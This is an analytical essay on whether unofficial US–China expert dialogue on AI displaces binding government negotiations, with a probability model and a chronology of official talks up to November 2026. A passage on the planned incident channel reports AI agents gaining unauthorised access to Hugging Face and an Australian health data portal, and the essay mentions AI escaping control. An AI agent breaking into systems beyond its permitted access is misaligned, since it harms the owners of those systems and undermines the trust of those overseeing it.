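# Whether binding US–China AI negotiations are available for unofficial dialogue to displace

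## What is the displacement worry, and what counts as a binding negotiation?

The United States and China are the two leading developers of advanced AI, and for about seven years experts from both countries have met to discuss its dangers without speaking for their governments. They have talked about AI in military systems, terrorists who might use AI to build biological weapons, and AI systems that escape human control. Government officials held only one dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and none in the next two years. In May 2026 the two presidents agreed to restart the official dialogue.

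A critic of the expert meetings could argue that they make such gaps easier to tolerate, because neither government feels much pressure to negotiate an agreement limiting what it may do while scientists and former officials keep talking. The displacement worry is the claim that unofficial dialogue makes binding talks between the two governments less likely. Assessing it requires asking what would have happened without the unofficial meetings, which is hard when "dialogue", "agreement" and "binding" are all used loosely in this subject.

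### Official talks and unofficial dialogue

In diplomacy, official talks, or Track I, bring together people who represent their governments and can commit them. Unofficial dialogue, or Track II, brings together experts, scientists and former officials who speak for themselves. *Topics for Track IIs*, an issue brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), defines Track II as informal contact between private citizens or groups. Dialogue that some serving officials also join in a private capacity is usually called Track 1.5, which IAPS still counts as unofficial.

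The longest-running unofficial dialogue on AI, between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing, covers AI and national security. It was in its seventh year when Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) recorded two of its American participants, Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, discussing what it can and cannot do. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) include more scientists. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first two meetings in October 2023 and March 2024, and both ended in joint declarations on dangers including terrorist misuse and loss of control.

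In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation that keeps a database of these meetings, counted eight AI-focused Track 1.5 or Track II dialogues between China and Western countries since 2022. Only two of them dealt mainly with the safety of the most advanced systems. Concordia AI put the number of US–China dialogues on all subjects at 40 or more. Shortly before the September 2026 summit, Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, reported in the newsletter ChinaTalk that Concordia AI now counts 12 Track IIs on AI between China and the West. The two counts may follow different rules, so the rise from eight to 12 is only a rough guide to growth. Both also include dialogues with Western countries other than the United States.

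The boundary between official and unofficial dialogue is less clear than the track numbers imply. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, expect participants from Chinese institutions to have closer government connections, on average, than their American counterparts. In *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors and has funded several US–China dialogues, avoids the term Track 1.5 because Chinese participants attend only with the Communist Party's permission and both sides usually brief their officials afterwards. Information from an unofficial meeting therefore reaches government fairly easily, but the participants have no authority to commit a ministry to anything. Edelman regards this as an advantage, since experts can try out ideas while governments keep "total deniability" about the results.

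### The worry in its strongest form

Suppose that some officials in each capital want enforceable limits on AI and could persuade their leaders to negotiate. Negotiating takes months of senior people's time, starts fights at home and may expose secrets. Unofficial dialogue provides some of the same benefits, such as information about the other side, some reassurance and a sense that somebody is dealing with the problem, with almost no political risk. A negotiation then has less to add but is no easier to hold, so some leaders who would have negotiated decide not to. On this account, displacement doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith, and better dialogue might even make it more likely.

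Unofficial dialogue could displace official negotiations if officials come to see it as enough. An official who reads a full report of an expert meeting may conclude that the channel exists and the matter is being handled. Some remarks encourage this conclusion. Founders Pledge reports that some Track II practitioners see official diplomacy as a mere discussion of "administrative details" once the experts have solved the real problems. CISS, the Tsinghua centre on the Chinese side of the Brookings dialogue, introduced an episode of its discussion series by suggesting that keeping channels open may itself become a form of risk mitigation. That is probably true up to a point, and the same episode discussed the importance of restarting official talks, but a minister who wanted to do no more could use the remark as a justification.

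Dialogues could also displace negotiations by taking up staff and attention. Few people understand both frontier AI and US–China diplomacy, and the bureaucracies that would have to negotiate are thinly staffed. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies with some part in governing frontier AI, none of which is clearly responsible for risk diplomacy with China. Beijing has a similar problem. If the few specialists spend their time preparing workshops and debriefing one another, they have less left for drafting a treaty. But the scarcity also supports the opposite conclusion, that dialogues help official work. Edelman, who has worked in government, says that officials have no time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies and rely on outsiders for them. Founders Pledge calls this a "diplomatic subsidy" because experts do work that diplomats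 would otherwise leave undone. Competition for money is a minor concern, since Founders Pledge puts a typical session at $100,000 to $300,000 and private donors pay for many of them. Dialogues would therefore displace negotiations in this way only if they drew people away from official teams, and most participants were never on one.

Leaders might also cite the dialogues when legislators or allies ask what they are doing about AI. This looks like the weakest of the mechanisms. A president gets little credit for a meeting of professors, and Track II is useful because governments can deny involvement, which makes its results hard to claim. Official talks suit the purpose much better. Kimmel observes of government-to-government dialogue that both sides may have reasons "to want to talk but do nothing": to add an item to a thin summit document, to look like a responsible power, or to stall binding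 instruments. If an empty official dialogue delayed a treaty, that would be a kind of displacement, but the experts in unofficial talks would not have caused it.

Founders Pledge raises the worry in one line of its list of risks, warning that badly conducted Track II dialogues "can short-circuit track 1 diplomacy". It does not explain how this would happen or give a case, and its remedy is for organisers to keep governments informed. This suggests that it has in mind miscommunication between experts and diplomats, which is a smaller problem than experts taking the diplomats' place. It concludes that the benefits of dialogues often outweigh the risks. Since Founders Pledge pays for such meetings, its favourable conclusion is unsurprising, but its admission of the risk is more telling.

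Guides for organisers of AI dialogues focus on harms other than displacement. Guest and colleagues list three: increasing interest in AI capabilities, reducing the influence of people who care about safety, and spreading technical know-how. Under the second, they mention that officials may see participants' actions as unauthorised foreign policy and react against them. That could damage official diplomacy, but by provoking governments rather than satisfying them. The IAPS brief lists the spread of dangerous knowledge and the accidental disclosure of a country's capabilities. The strong form above is therefore a reconstruction from these related remarks and the logic of substitution, and nobody named here defends it in full.

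The timing gives the worry some surface plausibility. China Focus' contest essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) states that official cooperation on AI policy broke down under the second Trump administration while unofficial research cooperation intensified. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), a Chinese participant in the Brookings dialogue, called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks on the subject. Displacement would produce this pattern, but so would experts stepping in because officials had stopped meeting, or a general worsening of relations that closed official channels and left private ones alone.

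The opposite claim, the preparation effect, is that unofficial dialogue makes binding talks more likely or more productive. This claim appears in print far more often. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, credits Track II statements with informing later official negotiations. Unofficial dialogue could have both effects, on different officials or at different times.

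### What makes an agreement binding

International law defines a treaty more broadly than everyday usage does. Under Article 2 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty is a written international agreement between states, governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". A memorandum, a protocol or an exchange of letters can therefore be a treaty, and a document headed "Agreement" may not be one. China is a party to the convention. The United States signed it but has not ratified it, though it accepts much of it as customary law.

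An agreement between states is binding if they intended it to create legal obligations, and courts look for that intention mainly in the text and the circumstances. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting of Gulf foreign ministers bound Qatar and Bahrain, although Bahrain's minister insisted that he had never meant to conclude a binding agreement. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), a text from Beijing that October, is not binding despite its title, because it was drawn up by former officials and private experts who could not commit a state.

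A political commitment is a public or written undertaking by governments that creates no legal obligation. Examples include the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, which China and the United States both joined in 2023, and the 2015 undertaking by Barack Obama and Xi Jinping that neither government would support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. A state that abandons such a commitment loses trust and may face retaliation, but it commits no legal wrong, as it would by violating a treaty. After a serious treaty breach, the other side may also suspend its own obligations.

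Binding talks are official talks with a mandate to write a binding agreement. The mandate matters more than the name of the meeting. After the May 2026 summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of coming talks on "AI protocols", according to Concordia AI's newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. A protocol can be a treaty, like some of the best-known environmental agreements, or a set of procedures, such as the rules for answering a hotline. The word alone doesn't show whether Bessent had a legal text in mind, and the Chinese announcement gave no details of scope or content.

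### Legal force, verification and compliance

People who call for a binding AI agreement usually want a legal obligation, a way for each side to check the other (verification), and actual restraint. Agreements provide some of these without the others more often than one might hope.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is legally binding but has no inspection system, so it neither restrained the Soviet Union nor reassured it about American intentions. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then ran what Founders Pledge describes as the largest biological weapons programme in history. Ken Alibek, who defected from that programme, recalled that his colleagues took continuing American defensive research as proof of a hidden offensive effort.

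The 2015 Iran nuclear deal had the reverse combination. The US State Department described it as a set of political commitments, and nobody signed it, yet international inspectors monitored Iran's nuclear sites in detail. The inspectors were still reporting that Iran kept within the main limits when the United States withdrew in 2018. Verification and compliance existed for a time without a treaty, but they did not preserve the deal.

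The 2015 hacking pledge had neither legal force nor verification. Kimmel calls it short-lived and unenforceable, and points out that it covered theft carried out "with the intent" of giving companies an advantage, though neither government trusts the other to judge intent. Putting the same wording in a treaty would not have solved that problem. AI raises a similar difficulty because outsiders can hardly inspect what software can do, although the data centres that run it are easier to detect. The loss from displacement therefore depends on what the displaced negotiation would have produced, and might be small if the result would have been an unverifiable treaty.

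### Five steps from no contact to a verified treaty

Events can be placed on a scale that starts with no official contact on the subject. Each further step commits the two governments more deeply.

| Step | What exists | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Official talks | Government representatives meet on the subject | The Geneva meeting on AI, May 2024 |
| 2. Political commitment | Governments give an undertaking without legal force | The US–China pledge on commercial hacking, 2015 |
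| 3. Binding talks | Negotiators have a mandate to write a binding agreement | The US–Soviet Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, from 1969 |
| 4. Signed binding text | Both governments have signed | The SALT II treaty of 1979, which the United States never ratified |
| 5. Ratified and verified text | The treaty is in force and each side can check the other | The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, in force from 1988, with on-site inspections |

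The steps are ordered by depth of commitment, and governments need not take them in sequence. They can go from official talks straight to binding ones, and they sometimes choose a political commitment because it lets them avoid a treaty. Some texts bind from signature, so for them the fourth step already creates obligations. The Biological Weapons Convention would sit between the fourth and fifth steps because it is ratified but compliance is not verified. An agreement between two presidents to open a dialogue, like that of May 2026, promises only the first step.

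Unofficial dialogue can take place alongside any step on the scale, or when the governments are not talking at all, so it has no step of its own. The displacement worry concerns its effect on the third step. It rests on the assumption that Washington and Beijing would each send negotiators with a mandate to write a binding agreement on AI if the unofficial dialogues did not exist.

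## How much does the worry depend on binding talks being on offer?

Unofficial dialogue cannot displace binding talks if either Washington or Beijing would refuse them anyway. The worry is therefore stronger the more likely both are to accept binding talks, and three probabilities are enough to calculate how much stronger. All the numbers in the examples are illustrative, since nobody has measured these probabilities.

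### Loss, gain and the break-even point

Let p be availability, the probability that both governments would enter binding talks within a fixed period, such as one year, if there were no unofficial dialogue. Let d be the share of those available cases in which dialogue prevents the talks. Let g be the chance that dialogue brings about talks when none were available.

Without dialogue, the probability of binding talks is simply p. With dialogue, it is

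p(1 − d) + (1 − p)g

The loss from dialogue is p × d. Because d is a share and can't exceed 1, the loss can never exceed p. The gain is (1 − p) × g. Loss and gain balance when

g = pd / (1 − p)

If d is 0.25, dialogue prevents a quarter of the talks that would otherwise have happened. With p at 0.02, talks would be available in 20 of 1,000 versions of the same year, and dialogue would prevent 5 of them, a loss of 0.5 percentage points. To make up for that, dialogue would have to bring about talks in 5 of the other 980 versions, or about 0.5%. With p at 0.4, talks would be available in 400 versions and dialogue would prevent 100, a loss of 10 points. It would then have to bring about talks in 100 of the other 600, or about 17%.

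| Availability (p) | Share displaced (d) | Loss, in percentage points | g needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25% | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| 2% | 100% | 2 | 2% |
| 10% | 25% | 2.5 | 2.8% |
| 40% | 25% | 10 | 17% |
| 80% | 25% | 20 | 100% |

The g needed to break even rises faster than availability (p), because a higher p means dialogue has more talks to displace and fewer chances to create them. If availability is above 80%, dialogue that displaces a quarter of available talks makes talks less likely, however persuasive the experts are. If availability is 2%, even dialogue that displaced every available negotiation would lower the chance of talks by only two percentage points.

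Environmental economists have studied a similar dependence. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled polluters who accept a voluntary agreement because a legislature might otherwise regulate them. With a single firm, the amount of pollution the agreement prevents depends on how likely the legislation is. By the same reasoning, a voluntary scheme does the public little harm if the law it displaces would not have passed anyway. The parallel is imperfect because a legislature can impose a law on an unwilling firm, but nobody can impose a treaty on the United States or China. Both have to be willing at once, which tends to keep p low. If each government had a 20% chance of being willing and the two decided independently, p would be 4%. In practice each watches the other, so p could be higher.

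The formula counts only whether talks happen, but preparation through dialogue may also make them more productive. Suppose it makes the talks that go ahead 10% more valuable. With p at 0.4 and d at 0.25, talks go ahead in 30% of years, so the improvement is worth as much as talks in another 3% of years. This lowers the break-even g from about 17% to about 12%. A critic could argue that the break-even g should be higher, because governments willing to negotiate unaided are probably more serious than those that experts had to persuade, which would make displaced talks worth more than created ones. If they were worth twice as much, the break-even g would double, to 1% at the low availability and 33% at the high one.

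### Why a low p weakens the worry without refuting it

The expected harm from a half-point drop in the probability of binding talks is that drop multiplied by the value of the deal. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty led by the United States and China that would ban the largest AI training runs and put others under monitoring. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, and they argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. Suppose, generously, that binding talks would always produce such a treaty and that the treaty would remove a 10% risk of extinction. The half-point drop would then raise that risk by one in 2,000, or four million expected deaths among the eight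 billion people alive.

Many people would reject those assumptions. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI, forgo useful capabilities and risk leaking secrets through verification. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, thinks that a limit "could be crucial" but adds that nobody has settled when to relax it. But even a small fraction of four million deaths is a serious loss. The size of the stakes doesn't count against dialogue, because a negotiation that dialogue creates is worth as much as a similar one that it prevents. High stakes only make it more important to estimate d and g accurately.

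A low p also doesn't guarantee that dialogue does more good than harm, even though the gain it needs is small. The same distrust that keeps governments from negotiating may keep them from listening to their experts. If g were 0.1%, with p at 2% and d at 25%, dialogue would still do slightly more harm than good, by about 0.4 percentage points. People who defend dialogue on the grounds that the governments are unwilling to negotiate still have to give some reason to think that experts can change that.

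Availability probably also differs a good deal by topic. In Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, seven former US officials who had taken part in official US–China dialogues rated twelve possible subjects for government talks on AI. They gave only two, nuclear risk and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software, a better than 50% chance of meaningful progress. Misuse of AI for biological and other mass-casualty weapons came near the top once Kimmel combined feasibility with importance, partly because the two governments' interests roughly align there. Progress in a dialogue is a much lower standard than a mandate to write a treaty, so these ratings are better evidence of how the topics rank than of p.

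Limits on training are a harder subject. Kimmel thinks that China may read proposals for them as a covert attempt to contain it. American specialists disagree about whether such limits belong in the dialogue. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that put some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) objects that this treats a risk-reduction dialogue like an arms control negotiation. Military use seems easier to discuss. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. He added that this had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

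The critic's worry therefore applies less to expert meetings on loss of control and training limits, like much of the work of IDAIS. Binding talks on those subjects are probably the least likely to be on offer, so the meetings have little to displace. If dialogue displaces anything, it is more likely to be talks on nuclear command and military AI, close to the subject that Brookings and Tsinghua have discussed for seven years. The Brookings–Tsinghua meetings did not stop the two governments from agreeing in 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. But that agreement was a political commitment, and whether something firmer was possible remains unclear.

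### No talks now and no talks ever

If there is no chance that binding talks are on offer (p = 0), the loss is zero, and any positive gain g makes dialogue worthwhile on this measure. Refuting the worry outright therefore requires showing that p = 0 for every topic and period that matters. Evidence that the two governments aren't offering binding talks this year shows only that p is low for this year.

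Small annual chances also add up. If p is 2% a year and the years are independent, the chance of binding talks at some point in ten years is about 18%. If dialogue prevents a quarter of those talks and creates none, the chance falls to about 14%. The years are unlikely to be independent, since a crisis or a change of leader could make talks much more likely for a while.

There is fairly strong evidence that binding talks are not on offer now. In both the American and the Chinese texts, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) printed side by side, the purpose of the SI Dialogue announced in September 2026 is to "exchange views on risks and benefits". The November understanding on military AI did not appear in any written statement after the leaders met, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump has said that the United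 States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", and Kimmel calls treaties unlikely in the near term.

These are all facts or judgements about the present. Even Scher and colleagues, who strongly support a treaty, agree that the political will for one does not exist yet. They drafted one so that it would be ready if that will appeared. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the chance that the United States and China will be party to a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development at 16% by 2030 and 25% by 2035, though only 22 people contributed. Governments have reversed themselves on harder questions. In June 1967 the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin rejected Lyndon Johnson's proposal to limit missile defences, and five years later the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that did so.

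Binding talks can also become less available. After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, the economist Guo Shan said in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that Trump had less room to deliver what he had promised. Talks delayed by several years may also be worth less. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer an arrangement takes, the more AI chips could spread and chip supply chains loosen, which would make its limits harder to verify. The formula treats each year's p as given, so it leaves out any effect that dialogue today has on the governments' later willingness to hold binding talks.

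### What evidence bears on p, d and g

None of the three quantities can be read directly from the historical record, because each depends partly on what would have happened without the dialogues that took place. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability that an outcome would occur with a given cause and would not occur without it. If unofficial dialogue is the cause and binding talks are the outcome, that probability is the gain, (1 − p) × g. Tian and Pearl show that observed frequencies alone cannot determine it, and that even a perfect experiment generally gives only upper and lower bounds.

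Suppose someone could run history many times and found binding talks in 10% of years with dialogue and 10% without. Dialogue might have had no effect, or it might have stopped every negotiation that would have happened and created just as many others. The gain could therefore be anywhere from zero to 10 points, with a loss of the same size. Narrowing this range to a single figure requires a further assumption. Epidemiologists often assume "no prevention", meaning that exposure to a risk factor never protects anybody. Applied to diplomacy, this means that dialogue never stops talks that would otherwise have happened, so d is zero. Anyone who credits the dialogues with the whole rise in official contact since they began is making this assumption, and so takes for granted that the displacement worry is false.

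However, the record limits what a critic can claim. In seven years of unofficial dialogue, the two governments have not opened binding talks on AI. If q is the probability of binding talks in a year with dialogue, then p(1 − d) can't be larger than q, because it is one part of q. If q is 5% and p is 40%, d must be at least 87.5%. A critic who thinks binding talks were quite likely must therefore also think that dialogue prevented nearly all of them. If meetings of professors and retired officials seem unlikely to have had that much effect, the simpler explanation is that p was low.

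Evidence on whether binding talks are on offer has to come from outside the dialogues, from what each government says about being bound, what mandates it gives its negotiators, and whether it accepts legal limits on comparable technologies. Shared concern is weaker evidence. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 government and company documents from the two countries and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. The overlap was strong on how much users can find out about an AI system, which is not an obvious subject for a treaty between rivals. The comparison was also completed before Trump rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI, one of its main American sources.

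The best evidence on d would be a case in which officials who were ready to negotiate held back because experts were already talking. Failing that, officials' attitudes are relevant. Ryan Hass, who has worked on China policy in government, told Brookings that he had heard scepticism about unofficial dialogue both in office and since. Officials who think little of the meetings are unlikely to treat them as a substitute for their own, which suggests a low d. They are also less likely to act on what the experts propose, which lowers g.

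The timing of dialogues is a poor guide to d, since experts may step in where officials aren't talking. Jack Shanahan, a retired US general who took part in a dialogue in Thailand, said the point of such meetings is to have discussions that governments may not be able to have (Vincent 2024, *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*).

The evidence on g is mixed. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has taken up issues before either government had a full position on them, when outside ideas have the best chance of shaping one. But it had been running for about five years when officials met in Geneva in May 2024, in a meeting Hass calls "shambolic". The two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda, which the experts might have helped them prepare. Hass also says that progress in the unofficial dialogue comes in jumps after meetings that seem to achieve nothing,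 so a few years without visible results are weak evidence about g. How much experts can help depends on why governments stay away. They can help with an unclear agenda or a technical problem, such as how to count chips, but they have much less to offer a leader who understands the proposal and doesn't want to be bound.

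## What have Washington and Beijing agreed in official AI talks?

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026, and planned another round for 27 November 2026. Their presidents have raised AI at no fewer than five summits since 2023. The results so far are one sentence about nuclear weapons, an agreement to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, and an unwritten understanding about military AI. There is no sign that anyone involved had a mandate to write a binding text.

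Such a mandate would probably leave a record. An American agency that wants to negotiate an international agreement needs the State Department's approval under the Circular 175 procedure. Since 2023 the department has also had to send Congress the text of every binding agreement and of the more important non-binding ones. In China the State Council, the country's cabinet, approves the draft of a treaty before officials sign it in the government's name. Washington seldom publishes its approvals, so the lack of a published one proves little. The announced purposes of the talks are better evidence. The two governments have announced talks, exchanges of views and a way to pass on warnings, but never a draft agreement.

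| Date | Event | Step on the scale | Where the outcome appears | Could the other side check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Biden–Xi meeting, Woodside | Promise of step 1 | Both governments' written accounts | Yes, by whether talks followed |
| May 2024 | Geneva talks | Step 1 | Separate accounts, no joint text | Nothing to check |
| November 2024 | Biden–Xi meeting, Lima | Step 2, on nuclear weapons only | Written account | No |
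| May 2026 | Trump–Xi summit, Beijing | Promise of step 1 | Chinese foreign ministry announcement | Yes, by whether talks followed |
| September 2026 | Bessent–He talks, New York | Step 1 | Officials' remarks | Nothing to check |
| September 2026 | Trump–Xi summit, Washington | Step 2, on the incident channel | Written statements from both sides | In part |
| November 2026 | Trump–Xi meeting, Shenzhen | Step 2 on military AI, if Beijing confirms it | Bessent's spoken remarks | No |
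| 27 November 2026 | Next round of the SI Dialogue | Step 1, if held | Press reports of the plan | Outcome unconfirmed |

### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

On 15 November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. They announced no date or agenda, and the first meeting took six months to arrange.

Brookings calls the Geneva meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy at the White House National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation. According to Asia Society, the foreign ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, which manages relations with Washington, led the Chinese side.

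That description is slightly unfair to the Chinese delegation. The science ministry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the industry ministry all took part in supporting roles, according to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, an analysis by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. The two sides differed more in their leadership and aims. In Geopolitechs' reading, Beijing treated the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had with earlier climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks. The Chinese side was led by a diplomat who also handled the two countries' other disagreements, so an American asking how China tests its models would have been putting the question to someone with that broader brief.

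Each government's later account fits this reading. The Americans said they had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had protested against US restrictions on their AI industry. The two governments issued no joint text.

Beijing still expected the talks to continue. When Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, visited the senior diplomat Wang Yi in August 2024, the Chinese press release pointed to a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024). The two governments did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

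Presidents Biden and Xi made the firmest commitment of those years in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. The White House included this in its written account. The wording is narrow enough that a breach would be easy to describe, but neither side can inspect the other's launch procedures to detect one. Washington also gave up very little, because the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for such decisions. Before the 2026 dialogue began, Asia Society called the Lima affirmation the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

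### The gap and the Beijing summit

The Geneva channel and the State Department post that had helped run it both ended when the administration changed in January 2025. Asia Society attributes this mainly to the channel's staffing. The next official meeting on AI took place 28 months after the Geneva talks.

The Beijing summit of May 2026 restarted the talks. Trump and Xi had "constructive exchanges" on AI there, according to Zhu's *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (2026). On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two leading AI powers needed to work together. Both governments were worried about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). The two countries were then roughly where they had been after the 2023 Woodside summit, with a promise of talks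 but no published agenda.

Expectations for the talks, reportedly set for September, were low. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* relayed a Reuters report that Bessent would lead for the United States. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, thought the two sides would try to agree on basic terms, such as what defines a frontier AI model. In a Reuters story carried by ThePrint, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America also expected limited results, but said a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents would be an important start. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment added that the Chinese side had its own complaint, that the United States might not regulate its most advanced models enough.

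### The September talks and the two written statements

Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York a few days before the presidents' summit in Washington, as one item in the eighth round of their trade consultations. The first Chinese report, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive, a standard formula that does not indicate what was discussed. On 24 September the commerce ministry said that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This must mean the first under that mechanism, since the Geneva talks came earlier.

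The only substantive detail came from Treasury Secretary Bessent, who said the United States had proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that bear on national security (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). On the morning of the summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. Given that post, he is unlikely to have sent Bessent to negotiate limits.

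Different departments now run the dialogue. In 2024 the White House security staff and the State Department dealt with the Chinese foreign ministry, while in 2026 the Treasury deals with a vice-premier and the commerce ministry. The new arrangement probably fixes the Geneva mismatch, because Bessent and He hold similar jobs and already meet often. But it puts officials who work mainly on tariffs in charge of the AI talks, and it ties the dialogue to the state of the trade relationship.

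The White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September, and the Chinese foreign ministry published its own list of results. The documents describe the outcomes in similar terms, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In both, the governments agree to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to open a dialogue, with another exchange by November. They differ mainly in terminology. The American text uses "super intelligence", or SI, and records that the leaders agreed to use that term, while the Chinese text refers to a "China-US AI Dialogue".

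The matching texts go further than the Geneva talks, where the two sides produced nothing in common. Neither government can now easily deny that it promised a channel. But the White House gave no date for opening it and did not say which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share, as the Greek trade publication InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted.

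Bessent and He also handled the trade talks, which produced more specific commitments. China has agreed to import at least 25 million tonnes of soybeans and 10 million tonnes of coal from the United States over two years, and the two sides are working out better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Customs records will show whether the soybeans arrive. The new Board of Trade, which the presidents agreed on in May, held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The AI items are vague even though the two governments can write specific commitments, so the governments either didn't want to be specific about AI or did not yet know what to write.

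### What the incident channel would need

Suppose an AI agent built by an American company accidentally gets into a Chinese hospital's network. For the channel to help, the company has to notice and tell the US government, which has to decide the incident is serious enough to report. Somebody in Washington then has to contact somebody in Beijing who understands the message and believes it.

In September, the two governments had settled little about how their planned AI incident channel would work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Triolo said that each would first need a domestic system that makes large AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel.

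Specialists disagree about the threshold. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent that gains unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings puts the threshold higher, at serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thinks that anything involving nuclear command should reach the two leaders quickly.

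In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and another got into an Australian government health data portal. If an agent did the same to a Chinese government portal, Triolo's rule would call for a warning to Beijing, but Chan's might not unless the intrusion did serious damage. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

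Each side would know whether the channel existed, whether anyone answered, and whether a foreign agent had turned up in its own networks without warning. But if an AI system escaped control inside an American laboratory and went no further, Beijing would have nothing to find, and Washington would have the same problem with a Chinese laboratory. The channel would therefore be easiest to check for incidents that cross the border, which are also the most likely to start a crisis.

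A channel of this kind could be binding. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a legally binding agreement that required each to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. A duty to report AI incidents could take the same form without limiting what either country builds. Nothing in the September texts suggests that the two governments intend this. Even McGuire, who wants negotiated limits on AI, told a panel that the summit's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear.

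### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue at a gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which also runs Track II meetings. The Treasury released the prepared text the same day. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

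Bessent said the two sides would exchange best practices for testing and evaluating advanced models before release, exchange best practices for keeping human judgement in command of the technology, and set up the direct channel for serious incidents. They had already agreed only to the channel. For the other two, Bessent said "we also expect to exchange", and exchanging practices does not oblige anyone to follow them. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggested that the two sides next discuss a firmer subject, what developers must do before they release a system.

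More than six weeks after the summit, Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the channel for AI talks, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

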